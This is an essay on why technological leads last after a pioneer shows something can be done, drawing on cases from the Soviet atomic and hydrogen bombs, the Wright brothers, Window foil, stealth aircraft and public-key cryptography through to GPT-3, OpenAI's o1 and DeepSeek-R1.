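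The American government released the Smyth Report to the public on 12 August 1945 (Wellerstein 2012, *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*). The report showed which ways of making bomb material had worked, which reduced the number of routes worth trying in a way that Hiroshima alone could not. It left out most of the chemistry, metallurgy and weapon engineering. Soviet officials quickly had it translated, and their engineers used it as a checklist of problems and as a textbook for thousands of new recruits, few of whom could have seen the stolen papers. Kurchatov wasn't allowed to tell most of his own scientists about the intelligence, and they attributed his good choices to intuition. For the workforce at large, the report probably mattered more than the spies.

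None of this supplied uranium, and in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough. That spring, Khariton and a colleague had found about a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov reckoned saved a year in building the first reactor. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. According to an undated top-secret assessment reproduced by History Commons, uranium and the building of large plants were the main limits on the Russians. The reactor that made plutonium for the bomb started only in June 1948, and Holloway says that problems closed it for a year. The Soviets had no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

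The stolen design therefore reached Moscow about four years before the Soviets had the material to build it. That limits how much time it could have saved them, except by sparing them a false start on a plutonium bomb that would not have worked. The demonstration best explains why the programme grew so large in August 1945, but not why it took until 1949 to produce a bomb, which was mainly due to trouble with uranium and reactors. If Stalin had given the same order after reading the MAUD Report, the search for ore would have begun earlier, although in 1941 he had no men to spare for it.

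### The hydrogen bomb

A few years later a mere announcement started a Soviet programme. In the summer of 1949 Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with a hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission bomb to set off nuclear fusion. Beria was busy with the first atomic test and did nothing. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would develop such a weapon, and within about four weeks Stalin had signed decrees to build one. In his covering letter, Beria explained that the enemy was going to have one.

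The Americans did not yet know how to build a hydrogen bomb when they announced their programme. Bethe wrote in 1952 that work in 1950 had shown every important point of that programme to be wrong. Fuchs had passed these early ideas to Moscow, and Soviet designers worked on them without success until early 1954. The bomb they tested in August 1953, with a yield of 400,000 tons of TNT, used a different idea, from Andrei Sakharov. So the announcement was enough to start the Soviet work, and the stolen ideas misdirected part of it.

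The first full American test, in November 1952, had less effect than Truman's words, although its yield was ten megatons. In 1996 Holloway listed the test among the events that made the Soviet effort more urgent, but by 2018 he had seen a newly released memo showing that Soviet officials did not know the yield and were not even sure that the explosion had involved fusion. By the spring of 1954 Soviet aircraft were collecting radioactive debris, and the Soviets recognised the next American series as thermonuclear. This seems to have pushed their designers towards the idea the Americans had used, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb based on it in November 1955. Before that test, Kurchatov and his colleagues told the party leadership that the Americans had probably found the same principle, judging by the size of the American explosions.

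### The Wright brothers

The Wright brothers hid a working machine from rivals who doubted that they had one. On 17 December 1903 Orville and Wilbur made four powered flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, the longest lasting 59 seconds. On 5 October 1905 Wilbur flew about 24 miles in 39 minutes near Dayton, Ohio. The brothers then stopped flying until May 1908 because they feared that competitors would copy the aeroplane before they had sold it. They asked governments to sign a contract before seeing it fly and would take no money until it had performed, but governments wanted to see it first.

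Many Europeans thought the reports of the Wright brothers' flights were made up. In February 1906 the Paris edition of the *New York Herald* called the brothers "either fliers or liars". French experimenters had known about the Wrights' gliders since 1903, when the engineer Octave Chanute, a friend of the brothers, lectured about them in Paris. Some built rough copies that flew badly, and took this as a reason to doubt the reports from America. Disbelief kept rivals from studying the Wrights closely, but it also kept buyers away. In October 1906 Wilbur told Chanute he was convinced nobody else would develop a practical flying machine within five years.

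Europeans knew that powered flight was possible. Alberto Santos-Dumont flew 220 metres near Paris in November 1906, and Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit in January 1908. But their aircraft lacked good control in roll, the tilting of the wings from side to side, and skidded through flat turns. On 8 August 1908 Wilbur Wright flew for less than two minutes at a racecourse near Le Mans and made smooth, banked turns. The French aviator Léon Delagrange said that the French were beaten. Ernest Archdeacon, a patron of French flying who had been among the loudest doubters of the Wrights' claims, publicly admitted he had been wrong.

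On 25 July 1909 Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel in a monoplane that twisted its wings for balance, as the Wrights' machine did. At the Reims air meeting in late August, Farman flew 180 kilometres in just over three hours in a plane that used hinged flaps, called ailerons, for balance. The gap had closed within about a year of the flight at Le Mans and less than three years after Wilbur's forecast.

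The Wrights' American patent, issued in May 1906, had already described the twisting of the wings with drawings, but few Europeans saw why it mattered until they watched it work. French makers' own progress also did much to help them catch up, since they already had light engines and had been making short flights for nearly two years. If Wilbur had flown at Le Mans in 1905, they would probably have taken longer.

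### Weapons held back for fear of the lesson

Britain developed radar-jamming foil, codenamed Window, but hesitated to use it. Bomber crews dropped bundles of metallised strips cut to about half the wavelength of the enemy's radar, and each bundle gave an echo like an aircraft's. Trials in early 1942 showed that it worked. Bomber Command wanted it, but Fighter Command and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, objected that it would blind British night-fighter radar too. The first raid would also scatter strips over Germany, where anyone could measure one and copy it with foil and scissors, so the British assumed that any lead would be very short.

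German engineers had already found the same trick and tested it in 1942 at Düppel, near Berlin. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, stopped the work and kept it secret for fear that the British would learn of it. Each side was protecting an idea that the other already had. Secrecy hurt the Germans more, because it also kept their own radar engineers from preparing a countermeasure.

By the summer of 1943 Germany had few bombers left in the west, and British night fighters were getting better radar. Churchill agreed to use Window, and on the night of 24 July 791 bombers set out for Hamburg. Twelve of them, about 1.5 per cent, failed to return. Raids on German cities that year commonly lost four or five per cent of their bombers.

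The fear proved partly right. German aircraft began dropping foil over England that autumn and used it again in the raids on London in early 1944. It confused some British radar, but the raiders were too few to do great damage. German defenders also recovered quickly. They sent fighters to hunt freely in the bomber stream and fitted them with a new radar on a different wavelength. On 30 March 1944 Bomber Command lost 95 of the 795 aircraft it sent to Nuremberg. The objection to using Window was fair in the spring of 1942, when German bombers were attacking English cities, but it grew weaker as they left for other fronts. British crews flew without Window for about 15 months after it was ready.

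The Allies guarded the proximity fuze for even longer. This tiny radio set in the nose of a shell exploded the shell when it came close to its target. The American cruiser Helena first shot down an aircraft with it in January 1943. For almost two more years, Allied commanders allowed it only where a dud would fall into the sea or on friendly ground, including in southern England against German flying bombs in the summer of 1944. They feared that the Germans would recover a dud, copy it and use the copies against Allied bomber formations. The Allies had far more bombers than Germany did, so they would have lost more if both sides had the fuze.

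The fuze was much harder to copy than foil, because its glass valves had to survive being fired from a gun and factories had to make them by the million. As the war drew on, this difficulty favoured releasing the fuze, since a German copy that took a year or more to produce would come too late. In October 1944 the Allied chiefs of staff approved its use in land artillery from late December. The German offensive in the Ardennes on 16 December led commanders to use it some days early, and shells bursting above the ground killed many soldiers in the open.

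Germany surrendered less than five months later without bringing a proximity fuze into regular service. Its engineers had worked on their own designs since before the war, so they already believed such a fuze could be made. The fear of a quick copy was probably exaggerated, although the war ended too soon to show what Germany could have done with a captured shell and another year.

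## Were long leads kept by disbelief, by difficulty or by lack of interest?

A lead can last without a disbelieving rival, as the proximity fuze shows. In the search rule (p × r × V > C), disbelief is a low p, difficulty is a low r and often a high C, and lack of interest is a low V. Any one of these can stop a rival from searching.

Disbelief, difficulty and lack of interest look alike from the outside, but a demonstration helps to tell them apart, because it usually changes p much more than r or V. A rival held back only by disbelief should then start at once and take about as long as the pioneer did. One that faces difficulty will start but take many years, and one that doesn't want the capability won't start. Stealth aircraft allow this test, because the United States announced its work on them long before any rival had one.

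### A theory that Moscow published

A radar finds an aircraft by its echo, and engineers express the strength of the echo as a radar cross-section. Detection range varies with the fourth root of the cross-section, so halving the echo shortens the range by only 16 per cent, and a tenfold cut shortens it by 44 per cent. Shortening it by 90 per cent requires a 10,000-fold cut. An engineer who expected only modest cuts had good reason to put weight and money into speed or jamming instead.

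Large cuts in radar echo come mainly from shape. A tilted flat surface reflects most of a radar wave away from the radar, as a mirror would. Once a designer has tilted every surface, much of the remaining echo comes from edges and tips. The standard method of calculation, physical optics, is inaccurate there because it treats the electric current on each patch of skin as if the patch were part of an endless flat sheet. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to add the extra currents that flow near edges, which IEEE's *Physical theory of diffraction* calls nonuniform or fringe currents.

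Ufimtsev worked at a radio-engineering institute of the Soviet Defence Ministry, and a Moscow publisher brought out his book in 1962. The US Air Force translated it in 1971. In 1975 Denys Overholser, a radar specialist at Lockheed's secret design shop, the Skunk Works, saw that he could use it to calculate the radar echo of an entire aircraft if the aircraft consisted of flat panels. Ben Rich, who ran the Skunk Works, called Ufimtsev's work "the Rosetta Stone breakthrough for stealth technology". Overholser's program added up the contributions of the panels and their edges. Computers of the time could not do the same for curved surfaces, which is why the F-117 has flat panels. Lockheed's demonstrator, Have Blue, flew in December 1977.

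According to MiGFlug's *The Soviet Scientist Who Accidentally Gave America Stealth*, the Soviet authorities let the book out and did not use it themselves because the military saw no weapons value in it. This is weak evidence, since MiGFlug is a commercial blog. Rich gives a similar account in his memoirs, where Ufimtsev, by then teaching in California, recalls that senior Soviet designers had no interest in his theories. Both accounts are second-hand, but both describe indifference more than a considered judgement that stealth was impossible.

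Soviet indifference to Ufimtsev's 1962 work is easy to understand. It gave a way to calculate a shape's radar echo, but did not show that a shape with a tiny echo could fly. Have Blue, the American stealth prototype, was so unstable that it needed computers to stay in the air, and nobody had suitable ones in 1962. The US Air Force also did nothing remarkable with the translation for four years. The Americans became keen after the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, when Israel lost about a hundred aircraft in under three weeks, most to Soviet-built missiles and guns. In a war with the Soviet Union, American pilots would have had to fly through even denser defences of the same kind. Soviet planners relied mainly on ballistic missiles to reach the United States, so they had less need of an aircraft that could slip past radar.

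### Thirty years after the announcement

On 22 August 1980, after leaks to the press, Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced that the United States could build aircraft that existing air defences could not successfully intercept. He did not reveal how the technology worked. The F-117 became operational in October 1983, flying at night from a remote base in Nevada. The Air Force released the first photograph of it in November 1988, and in January 1991 F-117s bombed Baghdad, which had strong air defences, without losing an aircraft.

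Russia's first comparable aircraft, the Su-57 prototype, flew in January 2010. China's J-20 flew a year later and entered service in 2017. The American capability lead, measured from the first operational F-117s to the J-20's entry into service, lasted about 34 years, all of it after Brown's announcement.

A sceptic in Moscow or Beijing could have dismissed an announcement made during an election campaign, but not the 1991 raids on Baghdad. Even if rivals disbelieved everything until then, which is unlikely, disbelief would account for only eight of the 34 years.

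The Soviet Union responded to American stealth. In the early 1980s the Mikoyan design bureau began work on a next-generation fighter, partly aiming for a smaller radar echo. Soviet engineers also worked on radar-absorbing coatings and on radars with wavelengths of a metre or more, against which careful shaping is much less effective. The evidence for what these engineers believed is mostly recollection, but the Soviet Union probably wouldn't have spent money on this work if they had thought stealth was a bluff. They seem to have accepted that it worked and given priority to countering it. Then the Soviet state collapsed and the money ran out. The Mikoyan prototype first flew in February 2000, with a shape much less stealthy than the American designs of the 1980s.

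The countermeasures had some success. In March 1999 a Yugoslav battery found an F-117 with an old long-wave radar and shot it down with a missile system designed around 1960. The Americans had made this easier by flying predictable routes. According to the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli in War on the Rocks, progress in radar and signal processing has since eroded some of the advantages of early stealth aircraft. Croatia's wartime chief of staff later said that Chinese agents had bought pieces of the wreck from local farmers. If so, China had samples of the aircraft's skin almost twelve years before the J-20 first flew.

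### The argument from complexity

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that this slowness is typical of modern weapons. They think the complexity of weapons has grown so fast that copying no longer saves time or money. Many scholars had assumed the opposite, that a rising state enjoys an "advantage of backwardness" because it can copy the leaders' research instead of paying for its own. But the imitator needs its own laboratories, suppliers and experienced engineers before a stolen drawing is of much use, and by the time it has them it has paid most of the cost of inventing the weapon. Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, sums up the consequence for espionage by saying that China will not be able to steal its way to the top.

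Stealth aircraft are especially sensitive to small errors. Rich recalled a test flight on which Have Blue showed up clearly on radar because three screws were not tight and their heads stood less than an eighth of an inch above the skin. Even a spy with every drawing of the aircraft would not have learned how ground crews prevent such errors.

The Gillis compare China's difficulties with stealth fighters to the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914. HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship that made its predecessors obsolete, entered service in December 1906, and Germany had its first equivalent in October 1909. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that Dreadnought combined existing technologies, and that Japan and the United States had the idea for an all-big-gun ship before Britain but built more slowly. A closer modern equivalent would be precision-guided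 munitions, which also combine existing parts and which China seems to have mastered better than stealth. The objection is a good one, because comparing an easy case from 1906 with a hard case from today exaggerates how much imitation has slowed in general, but stealth is still hard to copy.

The Gillis' *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) reports another objection to explaining long leads by complexity alone, raised by the political scientist Robert Farley. China may trail the United States in stealth, but it is ahead of every other country. If complexity were the whole explanation, rich countries with long experience of building aircraft, such as Britain, France and Germany, should have been ahead of China. They had less reason to try, because they could rely on American protection or buy American aircraft. In 1981 the West German firm MBB began to design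 a faceted stealth aircraft, apparently without access to Lockheed's work, and by 1987 it had tested a large piloted model in a wind tunnel. The engineers had got a long way in six years, but the project ended that year because their government did not want the aircraft enough to continue.

So stealth counts against disbelief as the main protection of a long lead. In the search rule, r was low and C was high for everyone, and V was high for only a few. With r at 0.03 and C at 2, even a rival certain that stealth was feasible would search only if the prize was worth more than 67. China eventually judged that the prize was worth enough, and by most outside estimates it has since built hundreds of J-20s. The Gillis' 2019 description of the United States as unrivalled in stealth now needs qualifying.

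### What the bomb designers could not write down

Part of the difficulty lies in skill. An essay by the sociologist MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), examines tacit knowledge in the design of nuclear weapons. It draws on interviews with nearly fifty current or retired staff of American weapons laboratories and compares the histories of national programmes. Los Alamos shows how badly good physicists can underestimate practical work. In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, who had to learn how to cast explosives without bubbles, mould plutonium, and fire many detonators at almost the same instant.

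Later programmes knew that a bomb was possible, and some had a description of one. Most of them still took longer than the Americans had.

| Country | Programme began | First test | Years | Tried to copy an earlier design? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | no |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | no sign of it |
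| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | no sign of it |

Britain is the most revealing case because it had both the design and the people. More than twenty members of its mission had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory, hoping it would spare them the laborious work done there, but it did not. None of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not attack. The shaped explosives for implosion shrank unevenly in their moulds, and the team filled the gaps with PVC tape. In November 1944 planners had imagined a research establishment of fewer than 400 people. By early 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, with more than 1,000 of them working on weapons.

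Other evidence supports the same conclusion less clearly. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, could read everything Los Alamos had written, yet its first two bombs fizzled in the spring of 1953. But Livermore had deliberately tried a new kind of core, which partly explains the failures. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan a proven design and that the Pakistanis still needed several years to master implosion.

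MacKenzie and Spinardi caution that the dates in the table don't show how long the design alone would have taken, because every country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and governments differed in urgency and money. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, the historian Michael Dennis calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower". He writes that it will probably not stop a determined programme, though it will cause early failures, delay and expense.

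Belief also mattered in ways the table doesn't show. France had physicists who had worked on the wartime project, but the feeling persisted there that only a superpower could afford a bomb. The British test of October 1952 weakened that feeling, and the French government committed itself to building a bomb in 1954. China's test in 1964 had a similar effect in poorer countries. In each case people already knew that a bomb was possible and learned that a country more like their own could make one.

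Hydrogen bombs followed a different pattern. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first thermonuclear one. Of the four countries that later made the same step, the Soviet Union, Britain and China were faster, and China took only three years. The Soviet Union took four years if its 1953 bomb counts, but that bomb used a different idea. Counting to its 1955 test makes it six. Doubts about whether any design would work had helped to delay the Americans, and later countries did not have those doubts. An example seems to save followers the most time when the pioneer's main obstacle was doubt or the lack of an idea, and the least when it was the slow growth of an industry and its skills.

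### Sapphire, and how long to keep trying

In the nuclear cases, belief and skill are hard to separate. The sociologist Harry Collins watched them interact in a physics laboratory. His paper *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) follows a measurement that Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had been reporting for about twenty years. The group claimed that sapphire could have a quality factor, or Q, of up to 400 million. The higher a crystal's Q, the more slowly its vibration dies away. In a crystal that vibrates 40,000 times a second, a Q of 400 million means that the vibration takes about 37 minutes to fall to half its size. Teams at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow wanted such crystals as mirrors for detectors of gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space. Until the summer of 1999, nobody outside Moscow had measured a Q above about 50 million,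 at which the vibration halves in less than five minutes.

Nobody had hidden the result, and it broke no law of physics. Most mistakes in such an experiment drain energy from the crystal and make the Q look too low, so a high reading was more believable than a low one. But Western physicists could not easily judge a Russian laboratory after decades of Cold War separation, and another of the group's early results had caused a public dispute. They also could not tell whether the Russians had better technique or better crystals, perhaps grown for military use, and the Russians did nothing to clarify.

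In the summer of 1998 the Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow, and then a Moscow researcher, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high measurement, but the Glasgow physicists came away convinced because they had watched the Russians work. Checkhov left them a crystal that he said was good. They tried twenty ways of suspending it over three weeks, and all of them failed. He then told them that he had checked his notebooks and the crystal was poorer than he had thought, and they still believed him. In June 1999, after another week with Checkhov in Glasgow, they measured a Q above 100 million.

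Part of what the Glasgow team had lacked was technique that papers describe badly or not at all. Checkhov hung the crystals on very short loops of fine Chinese silk, which he greased by running it across his nose or behind his ear. The team said that, above all, he taught them patience. They were used to accepting a figure after a morning's runs, while he would keep changing small things for days.

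Collins concludes from this that the surer a scientist is that someone else's result is genuine, the longer he will keep trying to repeat it. A physicist told him that anyone who didn't know that a helium–neon laser could work would never believe it, because getting one started takes so much patience. The rival in the search model gives up too soon for the same reason. Collins suggests that scientists should also publish how hard a task is, and imagines a paper reporting that a first success took 165 runs. If a reader is 90 per cent confident that a result is genuine, and expects each run to have a one-in-ten chance of success if it is, Bayes' rule lowers that confidence to about 4 per cent after 50 failures, less than a third of the runs in Collins's imagined paper.

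Disbelief caused only part of the twenty-year delay. Collins himself attributes at least some of it to missing tacit knowledge. Western laboratories also probably had their strongest reason to try when they began to choose mirrors for the next generation of detectors. The visits passed on both trust and technique. But trust came about a year before the successful measurement and kept the team working through a run of failures that might otherwise have ended the attempt.

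### The cipher that outsiders invented again

A secret can also end without any demonstration, because more people begin to want what it offers. Until the 1970s cryptographers assumed that two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange secret messages. James Ellis, an engineer at Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the British successor to Bletchley Park, assumed so too until he read a wartime American report about a telephone scheme. In that scheme the listener added noise to the line and later subtracted it, so the speaker needed no secret. In January 1970 Ellis proved that something similar could work for ordinary encrypted messages, though his proof relied on look-up tables too large to build.

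For almost four years GCHQ knew that "non-secret encryption" was possible in principle but had no practical way to do it. In late 1973 a colleague described the problem to Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had recently joined, and he solved it in an evening. In his method the recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but only someone who knows the primes can easily decrypt it, and nobody knew a quick way to recover them from the product. Cocks knew that an answer existed, the assurance Wiener thought so valuable. He was also a number theorist, so he looked in the right place. In 1974 his friend Malcolm Williamson found a related way for two strangers to agree on a key in public.

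GCHQ kept this secret and made little use of it, partly because computers were then too slow for arithmetic on such large numbers. Outsiders also assumed that people had to share a key before they could communicate secretly, and some defended that assumption. In 1974 Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, proposed a way for strangers to agree on a key. His teacher was unimpressed, and an expert reviewer advised a journal to reject the paper as out of step with current thinking in cryptography.

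In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, along with a key-agreement method much like the one Williamson had found at GCHQ. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found essentially the same system as Cocks. GCHQ had been about seven years ahead on the idea and about three and a half years ahead on the working system. Nobody has shown that the Americans knew of the British work, and GCHQ had not demonstrated it.

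An answer had become more valuable outside because banks, companies and universities were linking their computers, and strangers on a network cannot meet beforehand to exchange keys. Even people who thought a solution very unlikely could now sensibly look for one. Diffie and Hellman's paper then showed mathematicians exactly what to look for, and the MIT group found it in about five months. Experts' disbelief gives little protection once a problem attracts curious people outside their control.

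### The cases that nobody can count

Disbelief may seem to explain more long leads than it does, because it makes a better story than difficulty or lack of interest. An admiral who scoffs at the truth is more memorable than an engineer who believes a report and tries for fifteen years without success, or a ministry that never looks into the matter. Suppose that disbelief protected 10 long leads out of 100, and that difficulty or lack of interest protected the other 90. If historians retell half of the first group and one in twenty of the second, readers will meet five cases of disbelief and four or five of the others. They will conclude that disbelief explains about half of all long leads, rather than a tenth.

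The table of nuclear programmes lists only countries that went on to test a bomb, so it leaves out the clearest evidence that a capable country may simply not want one. Sweden worked towards a bomb after 1945 and had the scientists and the reactors, but gave up in the 1960s because its politicians decided against it. Iraq is missing because it had not managed to build a bomb by 1991, even though it had bought much of the equipment it needed from Western companies. According to Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, even the most successful buyers needed time to learn how to use what they bought.

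An opposite bias could make the known cases understate the share of long leads kept by disbelief, because the secrets it protected best may be missing from the record. GCHQ's work on public-key cryptography became public in December 1997, and only because the British government allowed it, as it had with Ultra. If that work had stayed secret, historians would date public-key cryptography to 1976 and would not know that Britain had ever had a lead.

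## What has happened in AI when one laboratory showed that something could be done?

In AI, rivals have usually matched a new capability within months of its announcement, whereas rivals took years to match the atomic bomb and decades to match stealth aircraft. The short intervals don't prove that the announcements helped. A laboratory may catch up because it learned that the capability was possible, because the pioneer published or leaked the method, because it trained its own model on the pioneer's outputs, or because it was already working on the same thing. Training a large model takes months, so a laboratory that matches a rival within a few weeks had almost certainly started before the announcement.

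### GPT-3 and the doubt about scale

On 28 May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model, or program that learns to predict the next word in a text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its predecessor GPT-2 had 1.5 billion, and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, the largest earlier model of its kind, had 17 billion. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-3 could translate, do arithmetic and solve word puzzles, although nobody had trained it for those tasks.

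In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that OpenAI was ahead because it believed in the scaling hypothesis and its rivals did not. The hypothesis is that simple neural networks become more intelligent as they grow and train on more data with more computing power, so researchers don't need to invent a new design for each ability. The rivals faced few other obstacles to matching GPT-3. OpenAI had described the design, which dated from 2018, and Gwern put the cost of training at about $5 million. By his figures, GPT-3 took only twice as much computing as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from Google's laboratory DeepMind. He wrote that DeepMind and Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had the hardware, budgets and people but lacked "the courage of their convictions". Five months after the GPT-3 paper, nobody else had published a dense model (one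 that uses all its parameters for every word) larger than Turing-NLG.

The doubters had reasons. Researchers measure a language model's errors in prediction by its loss. OpenAI had shown in January 2020 that loss falls along a smooth curve as computing grows, and the GPT-3 paper extended the curve:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is the computing used for training, in units of a quadrillion operations per second kept up for a day. GPT-3 used 3,640 of these units, for which the formula gives a loss of about 1.73. Each tenfold increase in computing lowers the loss by about 10 per cent, but the formula doesn't predict what a model with a given loss can do. Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted GPT-3's abilities in numbers. Although he had come to accept the scaling hypothesis, he had suspected from earlier large models that returns were starting to fall. A good laboratory could therefore accept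 the published curve and still think a bigger model was a poor use of money.

The value of success was also unclear. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later recalled that the company thought GPT-3 was "kind of cool" but "couldn't figure out what to do with it", according to Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*. Rivals may therefore have expected little from success, as well as doubting that scale would work. Gwern thought Google Brain was too practical and short-term to gamble, which fits lack of interest better than disbelief. He thought DeepMind did doubt that scale would work, because it expected to have to invent the right algorithms piece by piece. In his view, OpenAI had less to lose by betting on scale because it could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach.

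Gwern judged what rival labs believed partly from the absence of published models, which misled him. DeepMind's paper on its 280-billion-parameter model Gopher dates the training to November and December 2020. DeepMind must therefore have been preparing the run when Gwern wrote, on 26 October, that no model had come near GPT-3, but it didn't publish Gopher until December 2021. Huawei had announced a Chinese-language model with up to 200 billion parameters in April 2021, eleven months after GPT-3, and Meta released OPT, built to match GPT-3's size, in May 2022.

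OpenAI's lead in size lasted about half a year over DeepMind and about two years over Meta. All these rivals had the published method. Copying GPT-3's outputs probably mattered little, because they could train on the same kind of web text that OpenAI had used. Microsoft, Nvidia and Google were already building larger language models, so they had much of the engineering skill. In 2020, most of these rivals lacked the will to spend the money. Their doubt about scale, rather than OpenAI's secrecy, probably accounted for several months of its lead, but Meta's two-year delay also reflected engineering and other priorities.

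GPT-3 didn't end the doubt either. A sceptic argued in *larger language models may disappoint you* that bigger models would be better tools but wouldn't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 wasn't. GPT-3 had shown that a model of its size had certain abilities, but a laboratory about to spend ten times as much needed to know whether the next model would gain new ones. Some researchers changed their minds only after a larger model beat their own. In an account that New Savanna reproduces, a computer-vision researcher recalls spending months at Oxford on carefully designed networks, then walking around a park in shock in early 2021 after a simple system with far more computing beat them. In May 2022 Gwern described in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* how researchers had first scoffed at GPT-3 and then, within two years, dismissed its success as obvious.

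OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on an improved version of GPT-3, on 30 November 2022. In a later note to the same essay, Gwern calls this the industry's "Sputnik moment" and says he had failed to predict it. Google's chief executive ordered Google Brain and DeepMind to merge, and told DeepMind to concentrate on a competitor, Gemini, which came out in December 2023. Google already had a chatbot model, LaMDA, so it learned little from ChatGPT about whether a chatbot could be built, but it did learn how much the public wanted one. Stalin similarly learned more from Hiroshima about the value of the bomb than about whether it could work.

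### OpenAI's o1 and its followers

OpenAI disclosed much less about its next big advance, the reasoning model o1, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. It released a preview on 12 September 2024 and reported that o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, with one attempt at each. Its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 per cent. OpenAI said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that rewarded outputs become more likely, and that results improved with more training and more time to think. It showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, giving competitive advantage as one reason.

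| Reasoning model | Released | Weeks after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 10 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | 28 November 2024 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Google) | 19 December 2024 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 (Moonshot) | 20 January 2025 | 19 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 24 February 2025 | 24 |

Some of this work had begun before September 2024. In February 2024, researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, had published the reinforcement learning algorithm they would later use for R1. News of OpenAI's project had leaked, and Reuters had been reporting on it since November 2023. Release dates also depend on commercial decisions, so the table doesn't show that DeepSeek learned to build a reasoning model faster than Anthropic did.

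OpenAI also told rivals where to look when it named reinforcement learning, but they still had several methods to try. Many outsiders guessed that o1 graded each step of its reasoning or searched a branching tree of possible answers. DeepSeek reported in the first version of its R1 paper that it had tried both and neither had worked well.

### What DeepSeek says it worked out

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is the company's own account. The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which they had trained only to predict text. They gave it questions with checkable answers in mathematics, programming, science and logic, and collected 16 attempts at each. A program rewarded an attempt if its final answer was correct and its layout followed the rules, and nobody graded the reasoning.

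The algorithm then scores each attempt by subtracting the average reward for all attempts at the same question and dividing by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and the layout is ignored, each correct one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Over 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, the model produced about 5.3 million attempts. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches.

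This first model, R1-Zero, sometimes mixed English and Chinese and wrote solutions that were hard to read. To make R1, the researchers selected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, and people and another DeepSeek model rewrote them in a more natural style. The researchers trained the base model on these examples and then applied more reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME, slightly above the figure that OpenAI had announced for o1, a difference of about two questions out of 30.

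DeepSeek therefore claims to have found independently that rewarding correct answers is enough to produce long, careful reasoning in a strong base model, without examples of human reasoning. The base model has to be strong because if all 16 attempts at a question fail, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. A model that succeeds 15.6 per cent of the time has about a 93 per cent chance of getting at least one of 16 attempts right, compared with 15 per cent for a model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time. A laboratory with a weak base model would therefore have gained much less from knowing the method. DeepSeek had been developing its series of base models since before o1 appeared.

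Within days of DeepSeek publishing its method, a group at the University of California, Berkeley had tested part of it. They reported that a small model, trained by rewards alone on a number puzzle, had begun to check and revise its attempts. Solving a puzzle is far easier than matching o1, so the group's time and DeepSeek's aren't directly comparable. But the group's speed supports DeepSeek's claim that the method works without access to o1's hidden reasoning.

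### The distillation allegation

In late January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. OpenAI's terms of service forbid doing this to build competitors. It did not publish the evidence. Bloomberg reported that in autumn 2024 Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed were linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid interface.

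DeepSeek denies that it deliberately copied OpenAI's models when it trained DeepSeek-V3-Base. In an appendix to the longer version of the paper, the researchers write that they used only ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes told users that it was ChatGPT, but this is weak evidence of deliberate copying because it is nearly as likely if the company only collected web pages.

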